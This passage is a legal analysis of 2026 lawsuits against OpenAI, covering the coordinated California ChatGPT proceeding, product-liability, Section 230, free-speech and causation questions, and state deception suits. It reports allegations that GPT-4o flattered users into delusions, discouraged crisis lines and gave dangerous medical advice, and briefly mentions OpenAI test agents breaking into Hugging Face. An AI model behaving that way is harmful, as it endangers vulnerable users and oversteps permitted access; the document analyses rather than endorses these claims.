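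An internal procedure is more useful to these plaintiffs than a mission statement, because a company that skips its own test before a launch has arguably failed to take the care it considered reasonable. Soelberg's estate accuses OpenAI of putting profit ahead of users' safety, but it can prove that from the launch schedule without showing that OpenAI ever promised anything.

The Florida State plaintiff relies more on OpenAI's purpose than the Raines did, who used it mostly as background. According to CyberScoop, her negligence claim includes the argument that the nonprofit was founded on the premise that its large language models needed strong guardrails to keep them from threatening humanity. That history is doubtful, because OpenAI had no large language models when it began in 2015. But since she relies on the founding purpose, OpenAI could not answer her by pointing to the shorter mission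 statement in its 2024 tax return.

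## The coordinated California proceeding and its first legal questions

By 1 December 2026, 33 of the lawsuits over ChatGPT belonged to a single proceeding in San Francisco, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Coordination puts suits from different counties before one judge, who can settle their common questions once. Without it, judges in Los Angeles and San Diego might disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product.

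The suits stay separate, so each plaintiff still has to prove an injury and its cause, and a jury could find for the Raines and against Allan Brooks. The plaintiffs share the work before trial. In the petition for coordination, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court order, lawyers estimated that the first eight cases would require terabytes of electronic records and testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

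The lawyers relied on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a California appeals court favoured coordinating some 600 breast-implant suits against several manufacturers. Coordination is easier to justify for eight suits over one version of one chatbot. The appeals court also left the coordinating judge free to separate claims that don't fit with the rest, which could matter if the suicide and delusion cases turn out to need different treatment.

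### From the petition to a trial judge

The lawyers filed their petition on 14 November 2025. The Judicial Council assigned a judge in December to decide whether to coordinate the cases, as Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons note in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). Judge Murphy heard arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition on 3 February.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and Suzanne Adams's estate, both represented by the law firm Edelson, opposed it. The Raines probably had the most to lose, since their case was the oldest and OpenAI had already answered it. Murphy's order paused their case and eleven newer ones. Until a permanent judge took over, neither side could file motions about evidence or continue any dispute over whether a complaint was legally adequate. Murphy made a small exception, requiring parties who had begun exchanging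 evidence to keep negotiating in good faith over incomplete responses. Murphy also took OpenAI's own request to pause proceedings off the calendar because it was no longer needed.

Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported on 12 March that the Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an initial ten cases, two fewer than Murphy had listed in the recommendation. The reason for the difference is unclear, but lawyers can add cases later. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the council's order centralises the pretrial work in San Francisco.

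Judge Ethan P. Schulman was overseeing the proceeding by August. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), he approved the plaintiffs' lawyers' joint proposal for a team of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't. The joint proposal suggests that the firms had settled at least some of their differences since January.

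As of early December 2026, the leadership order appears to be the latest major step in the proceeding. The legal press had reported no ruling from Schulman on whether the claims are valid, no significant order on evidence and no trial date. The petitioners had expected OpenAI to file a demurrer in every case, a motion arguing that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if every allegation is true. Schulman's rulings on such motions could end some claims before a jury hears them.

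Murphy designated California's First Appellate District to review the rulings. A published opinion from that court would bind trial judges throughout the state, so the first appeal may matter more than the first verdict.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The nearest decided example concerns a different chatbot app, Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented personalities. Megan Garcia sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had been talking to characters on the app before he died by suicide that February. The two legal groups that filed her suit also filed the November 2025 suits against OpenAI. They told the San Francisco court that the Raines' original complaint "built in large part" on their work against Character Technologies.

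In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She did let the company assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

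Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss. She could have reached different conclusions after seeing the evidence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Schulman does not have to follow Conway's opinion. A federal trial judge's opinion binds no other judge, and Conway applied Florida law to the product question. The First Amendment and Section 230 are federal law, but a California trial judge must follow the US Supreme Court and California's appellate courts on them. Schulman may still find Conway's opinion persuasive, partly because so few others address chatbots. The petitioners themselves described a "paucity of appellate authority".

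### A product or a service

OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service" matters to the two strict-liability claims because California imposes strict liability on businesses that supply defective products, while people injured by a service generally have to prove negligence.

Some precedents favor OpenAI. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was managing California's coordinated suits over social media and young people's mental health, rejected the product-liability claims but let negligence claims continue. Her ruling doesn't bind Schulman either, but it is closer to his case than Conway's ruling in one respect, because Kuhl was a California judge applying California law in the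 same kind of proceeding.

The plaintiffs can also use *Winter*. The judges distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. They suggested software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product too. ChatGPT resembles a mass-produced tool in that OpenAI designs it once and supplies it to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom can inspect or repair it.

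Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the core question is whether AI models are more like libraries or "active advisors or participants". Her comparison captures the factual dispute well, but neither answer leads directly to product liability, because a library supplies other people's ideas and an adviser normally supplies a service. The plaintiffs need to describe the models as manufactured products whose features make them behave like advisers.

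Their lawyers seem aware of the risk. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 after weeks of conversations in which, he alleges, GPT-4o affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ.

National Law Review overstates the importance of the choice between product and service when it calls that choice "dispositive" if a court accepts OpenAI's description. If the court ruled that OpenAI provides a service, the plaintiffs would lose their strict-liability claims, and with them the rule that makes OpenAI prove that its design's benefits outweighed the risks. But their negligence claims don't require a product, and their allegations about rushed testing and ignored warnings are mostly about carelessness anyway.

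Even if ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs have to identify a defect in it. National Law Review anticipates the objection that nobody can trace a particular answer from a language model to a particular piece of programming. Lines's lawyers respond by comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after an update. On 30 October 2025, shortly after OpenAI said it had updated its model to handle distress better, Lines asked to speak with "the I AM". ChatGPT answered that it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being", although he alleges that it had spoken to him as Jesus for days in March.

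If the two sets of transcripts are accurate, a jury could conclude, without learning exactly how the model produces a sentence, that a safer design was possible. OpenAI could still argue that in March it didn't know how to build that safeguard.

The lawyers are less careful when they cite OpenAI's finding that an earlier model gave the desired response in only 27% of a set of challenging mental health conversations. They infer that GPT-4o was probably failing in the other 73%. By the lawyers' own account, OpenAI was testing models released after Lines's suicide attempt. OpenAI had also chosen difficult conversations, so the score doesn't measure how often the model failed in ordinary ones.

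### Section 230 and text that OpenAI's own model writes

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, mainly to protect websites from liability for what their users post. Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, but the service is not protected for information it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing.

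The plaintiffs have the more natural reading. OpenAI's model, not another user, wrote the message telling Soelberg that his mother's printer was a surveillance device. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Writing the whole message would seem to meet that test.

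OpenAI could answer that a language model learns from text that other people wrote and responds to what the user types. Courts have protected services that use automated tools to sort and recommend other people's content, and OpenAI could describe ChatGPT as a more elaborate tool of that kind. The argument is strongest where ChatGPT repeated a user's own beliefs. Lines himself, for instance, raised the idea that he was the "son of man." But ChatGPT allegedly added that institutions might be reacting to "something divine" in him, and he is suing over that addition.

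The plaintiffs can also argue that some of their claims don't depend on any message. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their complaint was about the app's design, not a post. Claims that OpenAI should have verified ages or limited what ChatGPT remembers are similar.

National Law Review considers a Section 230 defence "highly unlikely" to succeed, and that seems right. Character Technologies did not rely on one when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. Altman also made the defence harder for OpenAI to use when he told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for this technology.

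### Whether the First Amendment protects the output

The free-speech defence is more serious. OpenAI has apparently already raised it in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's argument against it. The California petitioners also expected OpenAI to raise it in its demurrers.

OpenAI can argue that its engineers make expressive choices when they train a model, or, as Character Technologies did, that users have a right to receive the model's output. Neither argument requires showing that a chatbot has rights. People ask ChatGPT about politics, religion and medicine, and a government order controlling its answers would raise a First Amendment problem. An award of damages can raise the same problem because it also discourages speech.

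OpenAI's best California precedent is probably *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). A 19-year-old killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, and his parents sued Osbourne and his record company. The California Court of Appeal ruled that the First Amendment protected the music because the songs were not an intentional incitement to imminent suicide. OpenAI can argue that the same reasoning protects a conversation about suicide.

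But the judges in *McCollum* also explained why the case differed from *Weirum*, in which a radio station was held liable for its contest. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and was not urging particular listeners to act in real time. ChatGPT replies to one person, within seconds, about that person's own plans. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that ChatGPT resembles the live broadcast in *Weirum* more than the record in *McCollum*. They can add that the First Amendment has never fully protected speech that directly helps someone commit a crime, a category that could include some of the alleged instructions.

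Schulman might prefer to avoid the question by separating design from expression, as Conway did. That works for age checks, stored memories and an automatic end to dangerous conversations. It works much less well for sycophancy, the plaintiffs' most common complaint, because a rule against agreeing too readily is a rule about what ChatGPT tells people. In Lines's case, it would require OpenAI to decide when a chatbot may affirm someone's religious beliefs and when it must treat them as symptoms. Doctors regularly make that judgement, but a court would have to be cautious about requiring it of a company that speaks with hundreds of millions of people.

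This favors plaintiffs with narrower allegations. Karen Enneking, for example, says ChatGPT falsely told her son that his messages could lead to a call to the police. A false statement about how a product works has a weaker claim to constitutional protection than a conversation about faith or physics.

OpenAI's possible defences are also in some tension. To use Section 230, it would have to call the output someone else's information, but under the First Amendment it might want to call the same output its own expression. The two positions would sound odd together to a judge, although lawyers can argue in the alternative and OpenAI could rely on its users' First Amendment rights alone.

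### Suicide as a break in causation

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal set out when a defendant may be liable for another person's suicide. A defendant who negligently caused someone mental harm may be liable if the harm left that person unable to resist the impulse or to understand the act. If the person understood the act and could have resisted the impulse, the suicide is a new cause and the negligent defendant is not responsible. The court applied a rule more generous to plaintiffs where the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress.

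This could unexpectedly help Joe Ceccanti's family. Their case looked weak on causation because he had stopped using ChatGPT and other people had treated him before he died, but they allege a breakdown so severe that he no longer recognised himself. That fits *Tate* better than months of apparently deliberate planning would. Lines, too, alleges that he believed God was calling him home. The families of people who wrote lucidly to ChatGPT about their intentions may have a harder argument to make, although despair can also overwhelm someone who writes clearly.

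OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old man sued the church whose pastors had counselled him before his suicide. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, and largely limited the duty to prevent suicide to hospitals and professionals who treat patients. OpenAI can argue that if a pastor who knows about a suicide attempt has no such duty, neither does a software company.

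The plaintiffs will try to show that OpenAI did more than fail to prevent harm. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, says that in March 2024 ChatGPT responded properly by urging her daughter to contact a helpline and consider therapy. By the summer of 2025, she alleges, GPT-4o was telling her daughter that crisis lines could "feel downright dangerous". Discouraging someone from seeking help is different from neglecting to suggest it, so *Nally* would be a poor guide to that allegation.

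The plaintiffs also have a more general answer to the argument that suicide automatically breaks the chain of causation. Courts often refuse to let a defendant rely on an intervening event when the risk of that event is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If OpenAI was negligent because it failed to protect suicidal users, a suicide is the harm one would expect. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a different chatbot would probably have changed the outcome.

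OpenAI's reply will depend on each person's history, as it did with Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Lines's complaint describes a manic episode on a flight on 10 February 2025, almost three weeks before he told ChatGPT that he believed he was the son of man. OpenAI can argue that the mania came first. His lawyers say he had managed his illness until the conversations intensified, and they call ChatGPT an "accelerant". Their evidence supports that claim better than it would support a claim that ChatGPT caused the illness. The weaker claim may also be enough to establish causation, because a contributing cause can be a substantial factor.

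Schulman could rule that some suicides break the chain of causation as a matter of law, but he seems more likely to leave most of these disputes until he can hear from experts. California judges can exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. Because research on chatbots and psychosis is new, OpenAI may have a better chance of defeating the delusion claims at that point than with a demurrer.

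### What AB 316 does to the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the "artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The lawyers for Carrier and Lines both quote this rule and say it applies to OpenAI.

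They quote only subsection (b) of AB 316. The statute also preserves a defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI can therefore still argue that a user's illness caused the death, that the user misused ChatGPT, or that nobody could have predicted what happened. It has made these arguments in public, and AB 316 does little to restrict them.

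AB 316 could matter more if OpenAI stresses how unpredictable language models are. OpenAI might say that it told GPT-4o never to encourage self-harm and that the model did so anyway. AB 316 prohibits OpenAI from using this to argue that the model is responsible, but probably still allows it as evidence that the company took reasonable care. Schulman may have to decide which argument OpenAI is really making.

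The statute doesn't treat ChatGPT's output as OpenAI's intention. Families who rely on the ban on deliberately encouraging suicide must still show that a person or company intended to encourage it.

Timing is another difficulty, because Lines attempted suicide in March 2025 and Carrier died that July, months before AB 316 took effect in January 2026. California courts presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct, though they do apply new rules of procedure to later trials. The plaintiffs would presumably call AB 316 a rule about what a defendant may argue in court, and OpenAI would call it a change in liability. The timing problem is clearer for another statute Lines cites, which restricts AI systems that imply they are licensed health professionals. It also took effect in January 2026, long after the medical advice he complains about.

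### Terms of use and misuse

OpenAI's terms raise two questions: whether a user's agreement can limit the company's liability, and whether breaking the rules defeats a claim. The answer to the first depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court created modern strict liability partly to stop manufacturers from setting the limits of their own responsibility by contract. If ChatGPT is a product, a $100 liability cap is unlikely to survive in a case about serious injury.

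If ChatGPT is a service, OpenAI has more room to limit its liability. California courts enforce some agreements that release a business from ordinary negligence, but they generally refuse to enforce releases from gross negligence. Section 1668 of the Civil Code also prevents a business from using a contract to escape liability for fraud or wilful injury. The allegations that Altman overruled safety staff could then help plaintiffs defeat the liability cap as well as support their claims for punitive damages.

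The arbitration clause could move a dispute out of court, a threat mainly to living plaintiffs such as Brooks. Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can hardly argue that she accepted its terms, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. OpenAI may also be weakening its position by supporting coordination in court, because the California Supreme Court's decision in *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024) made it easier to show that a company has given up arbitration by litigating.

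Breaking the terms of use doesn't bar recovery unless the use was also unforeseeable. Lines and Carrier both plead that they, or their relative, used GPT-4o in a "reasonably foreseeable manner", and cite Altman's acknowledgement that people use ChatGPT as a therapist. A judge seems unlikely to dismiss these cases for misuse before trial. Even the stronger claim, that a user got past the safeguards by deception, raises a question of fact that a jury would ordinarily decide.

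### The private suits filed since February 2026

The newer private suits cover a wider range of harms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes the April complaint of a woman who says her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. In May, according to Tech Observer, Paul Hebert alleged that OpenAI had ignored four notices about suicide that he sent in 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists a suit from the same month by parents who blame ChatGPT's medical advice for their son's fatal overdose. Carrier's mother sued on 11 June and Lines on 1 July. A pastor also says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment for a pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*), and the parents of a woman with epilepsy say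 ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five more private complaints on 13 and 14 October, the week eight states sued. One is a proposed class action over children's data. James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, brought the other four. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that ChatGPT led Habib into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that Hill and Works developed psychosis. It expects their suits to join JCCP 5431.

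### Whether the new complaints mention the deletion

Lines's lawyers do not mention that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. They could have included it, because they filed almost five months after the February reports and had updated their account of OpenAI's history with testimony from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman.

They do discuss the mission, repeating the accusation that OpenAI, Inc. "betrayed" its "core safety mission" and writing that OpenAI's early pledges "were not mere marketing slogans" but promises made to win public trust. But like the Raines, they date the betrayal to 2019 and quote the Charter's short sentence, not the tax return.

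Carrier's lawyers use the same "core safety mission" sentence. They don't mention the deletion in their description of the defendants or in any of their seven claims. They call her death "a direct contradiction of every safety promise OpenAI ever made", but the promises they quote are about the product, such as OpenAI's statements that it trains its models to be "useful and safe" and keeps improving its precautions. Tech Justice Law also doesn't mention the tax return in its announcement of the Habib, Hill and Works suits.

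Lines also accuses Altman of negligent undertaking, a claim the Raines did not make against him. He alleges that OpenAI had set up teams to meet its safety duties to consumers, and that Altman took over their work before the GPT-4o launch and did it carelessly. The claim depends on work Altman allegedly took on in the spring of 2024, when "safely" was still in the mission statement.

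## The states' lawsuits of 2026: safety claims as deception

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Texas also sued that month. California sued on 16 November over a different danger, AI agents that attacked another company's computers while OpenAI was testing them. The press had already reported that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement, so the states' lawyers could have used the deletion from the start, unlike the lawyers who filed the first eight private suits.

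The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement would have fit awkwardly into the states' lawsuits. The states accuse OpenAI mainly of deception, meaning that it told the public its products and testing were safe when it knew, or should have known, that they weren't. To prove that, their lawyers need promises of safety, and a promise OpenAI has quietly withdrawn is less useful than one it still makes.

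### Florida's ten claims

Attorney General James Uthmeier filed Florida's *Complaint* in Highlands County against Altman and five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), he accused the company of concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". He had already opened a criminal investigation in April, after officials reviewed the Florida State University gunman's chats, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

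Four of the ten claims fall under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law.

| Claim | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | OpenAI sold a dangerous product without adequate warnings, testing or age checks |
| Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | It offered ChatGPT, even to children, on take-it-or-leave-it terms |
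| Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | It misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, reliability, testing and human-like qualities |
| Children's data (FDUTPA) | It collected data from children under 13 without telling their parents or getting consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence (two claims) | It designed and tested ChatGPT carelessly, and launched GPT-4o recklessly |
| Strict liability (two claims) | ChatGPT had a defective design and inadequate warnings |
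| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The OpenAI companies, though not Altman, told consumers that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI endangered health and safety throughout the state |

Florida wants an injunction against these practices, damages (including punitive damages) and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Wilful violations include conduct that a company should have known was unfair or deceptive, which makes wilfulness easier to prove.

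The size of the penalties depends on what a judge counts as one violation. Ten misleading advertisements would cost OpenAI at most $100,000. If each misled user counted as a violation, a million users would expose it to as much as $10 billion. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. A judge would probably hesitate to impose the larger figure, but the uncertainty alone gives OpenAI a reason to settle.

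Much of Florida's evidence comes from press reports and private lawsuits. The state repeats allegations from the cases of Raine, Soelberg, Enneking, Shamblin and Brooks, which doesn't make them any stronger. Florida's lawyers also overstate one finding when they write that ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks in 86% of their communications. That figure comes from Adler's analysis of a single long conversation.

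The state also discusses ChatGPT's ordinary errors at length, including bad tax advice and invented court cases that judges fined lawyers for citing. Such errors would matter little in a wrongful-death suit, but they matter in a deception case because OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that it tells users in its terms not to rely on the output as their only source of truth, though people see advertisements more often than they read terms.

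Florida also devotes about thirty paragraphs to Altman's honesty, many of them drawn from an April 2026 New Yorker article. For example, he allegedly told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features that it had not approved. If true, this is serious, but he would have misled directors, not customers. Judges are generally wary of the argument that someone who lied on one occasion must have lied on another.

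Florida's claim about children's data also has a gap. It borrows its standard from a federal privacy law that covers general-audience services only when they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. The state infers OpenAI's knowledge partly from widespread reporting that young children use ChatGPT, but OpenAI could know from such reports that some users must be under 13 without knowing that any particular user is.

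According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI responded publicly that its models had repeatedly urged the people in the two attacks behind the suit to seek professional help, and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases. That is a reasonable reply to the accusation that ChatGPT assisted killers, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's marketing misled anyone.

### The mission as marketing

Florida's lawyers quote OpenAI's current mission in paragraph 47, under a heading that accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as "Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe". The quotation comes from an OpenAI web page on safety, where the company wrote that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This wording, which omits "safely", also appears in the 2024 tax return. On the same web page, OpenAI described safety as increasing AI's good effects by reducing the bad ones, and concluded that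 safety is "thus core to our mission".

By writing "thus", OpenAI treats safety as a requirement for AI that benefits everyone, so by its own account the mission covers safety without using the word. This reasoning supports OpenAI's best explanation for the deletion, that nothing of substance changed, but it also supports Florida's case. If OpenAI tells a court that the short sentence has always implied safety, it will be agreeing that it still promises safety.

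Florida relies on the promise in two of its claims. In its deceptive-practices claim, the state accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe, partly by "representing a dedication to safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission". In its fraud claim, it cites the mission alongside a slogan from OpenAI's LinkedIn account, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

Florida's suit gives the mission a much bigger role than the private suits did, because it treats the statement about the mission as one of the deceptions. The Raines, Brooks and Lines said OpenAI had betrayed a "core safety mission," but none of their claims depended on it. Florida also makes minor use of this older argument, citing the nonprofit's responsibility for the "safety mission" to explain why a Florida court has jurisdiction over the nonprofit.

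Still, the mission is probably the weakest of the statements Florida calls false. A company can be dedicated to safety and still sell a dangerous product, so the state has to prove that OpenAI's dedication was a pretence. It has some evidence. Jan Leike wrote to the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission", with "alignment and safety coming third". OpenAI had also promised 20% of its computing power to the team he led, but the state says the team received only 1% to 2%. However, that team worked on the dangers of far more powerful AI, and a judge might regard a company's statements about its purpose as sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally.

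The slogan about teenagers is better evidence because it names the product and the people it is supposed to protect, and a parent might act on it. OpenAI will point to the word "helps" in its defense. Florida's allegation that OpenAI misrepresented its safety testing may be stronger still, because a jury can compare what the company said about testing with what it did before launching GPT-4o.

Florida's 83-page complaint does not mention the deletion or Form 990. The word "safely" appears only in the design-defect claim, where the state applies the consumer-expectation test.

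Florida missed, or chose not to use, a more promising point from the tax returns. It quotes OpenAI's founding promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and says the promise lasted until March 2019, when the company created its capped-profit business. But OpenAI included that clause in its return for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024. If Florida is right about 2019, OpenAI kept making the statement for more than five years after it stopped being true, which looks more like deception than dropping the statement does.

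There is a good legal reason not to rely on the tax returns, though. FDUTPA covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which includes advertising and offering a service. A charity's IRS filing fits that description poorly, even though it is public, and hardly anyone consults OpenAI's tax returns when choosing a chatbot. Customers are much more likely to see its website and social media posts.

When several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was trying every day to "safely bring" people the benefits of AI "in a responsible way". This is close to the wording that had disappeared from OpenAI's tax return, which had included both "safely" and "responsibly". Lawyers can therefore cite a current promise of safety without relying on the old mission statement.

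### Why a state has less to prove than a family

Under FDUTPA, a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and leave that consumer worse off. Florida therefore does not have to find a parent who read the slogan, believed it and lost a child as a result.

| Issue | Family suing over a death | State suing over deception |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Must prove that a defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the death | Must prove that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers |
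| The user's medical history | Often OpenAI's main defence | Mostly irrelevant |
| Whether ChatGPT is a product | Decides whether strict liability applies | Unimportant, because FDUTPA covers goods and services |
| Section 230 and free speech | OpenAI can raise both about ChatGPT's replies | Both are weak defences for OpenAI's own misleading advertising |
| Terms of use | May limit damages or send the case to arbitration | The state never agreed to them |
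| Money | Compensation for the family's losses | Penalties for each violation, without proof of individual losses |

Most of the difficult legal questions in the coordinated California proceeding therefore matter much less to a state. Florida's deception claim would survive even if a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against the company for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, an implant that had injured many women. The state won by proving that the company's printed and online communications were likely to deceive, without having to prove that any particular patient had believed them or been hurt. A patient suing over her own injury would have had to prove that the implant caused it.

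Florida gives up part of this advantage by adding claims that require more proof. For negligence and strict liability, it must prove that ChatGPT caused harm, and for fraud, that consumers relied on what OpenAI told them. The state may also have trouble recovering for injuries to other people. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of a county's suit to make gun manufacturers pay for the public costs of gun violence. OpenAI will probably cite it against the tort and nuisance claims, where the state faces a similar objection that a third person inflicted the harm.

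To prove deception, a state must also show that OpenAI's account of its product was misleading as a whole, which the families don't have to show. OpenAI has published a lot about ChatGPT's failings. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains a warning that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida cites the report as proof that the company knew of the danger, but OpenAI can cite it to show that it disclosed the danger. Few parents read technical reports, so I expect the state to have the stronger argument if it can show that the advertisements left a different impression.

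Saying less about safety would give a company little protection from this kind of suit, though OpenAI's deletion of "safely" could look like an early example of that response. Under FDUTPA, an omission can be as deceptive as a false statement, and Florida lists the failure to warn of ChatGPT's dangers among the deceptive practices. The state's unfairness claim doesn't depend on any promise. OpenAI also wants parents to let their children use ChatGPT, and it would be hard to persuade them without saying that it is safe.

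### The eight states and the front of safety

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. The states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona's Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, framed her case the same way as the others, as the title of her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* shows.

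The eight allege that OpenAI put up a front of safety while selling a product it should have known was harmful. Bernard and Hendrix list several things that the states say made up this front:

- OpenAI's nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned
- its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research
- the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app

OpenAI's nonprofit status matters to this theory because people tend to trust a charity more than a business. Someone who believed OpenAI didn't need to make money might also believe it had no reason to rush a product out. The states argue that OpenAI kept benefiting from that reputation after it became a more conventional company.

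That seems right as a description of OpenAI's public image, but it is hard to identify a misleading statement behind it. OpenAI announced its restructuring publicly, and the nonprofit still appoints the board of the business. Probably few teenagers chose ChatGPT for its corporate structure, either. The age rating is probably more useful to the states, since a parent deciding whether to allow an app may well look at it. Bernard and Hendrix do not list the tax return among their examples.

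The suits differ mainly in what the states added to the shared text. Montana added a claim under its privacy law. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count follows from a dispute over a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Iowa Attorney General's Office led a coalition of states that demanded more openness from OpenAI about the attack. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

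Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that such AI is aligned with human values. They will struggle to win this in a consumer protection case. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents can order it to correct its advertising, add warnings or change how ChatGPT treats minors. Stopping a research programme would do little to remedy that deception, and there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values.

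At the announcement in Iowa, Attorney General Brenna Bird quoted Altman's recent remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She said the attorneys general refused to accept that (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). But the quotation may help OpenAI in court, because an executive who says openly that bad things will happen is not concealing the risk.

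OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. The company also said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". A qualification like "no system can be perfect" would have helped OpenAI if its advertisements had included it. "Industry-leading" is a new safety claim, which the states can also test.

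The attorneys general could follow the states' recent success against Meta, which agreed in August to settle claims over harm to children on its social media services. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) put the settlement at $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) put it at $16.7 billion. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, far more than have sued OpenAI.

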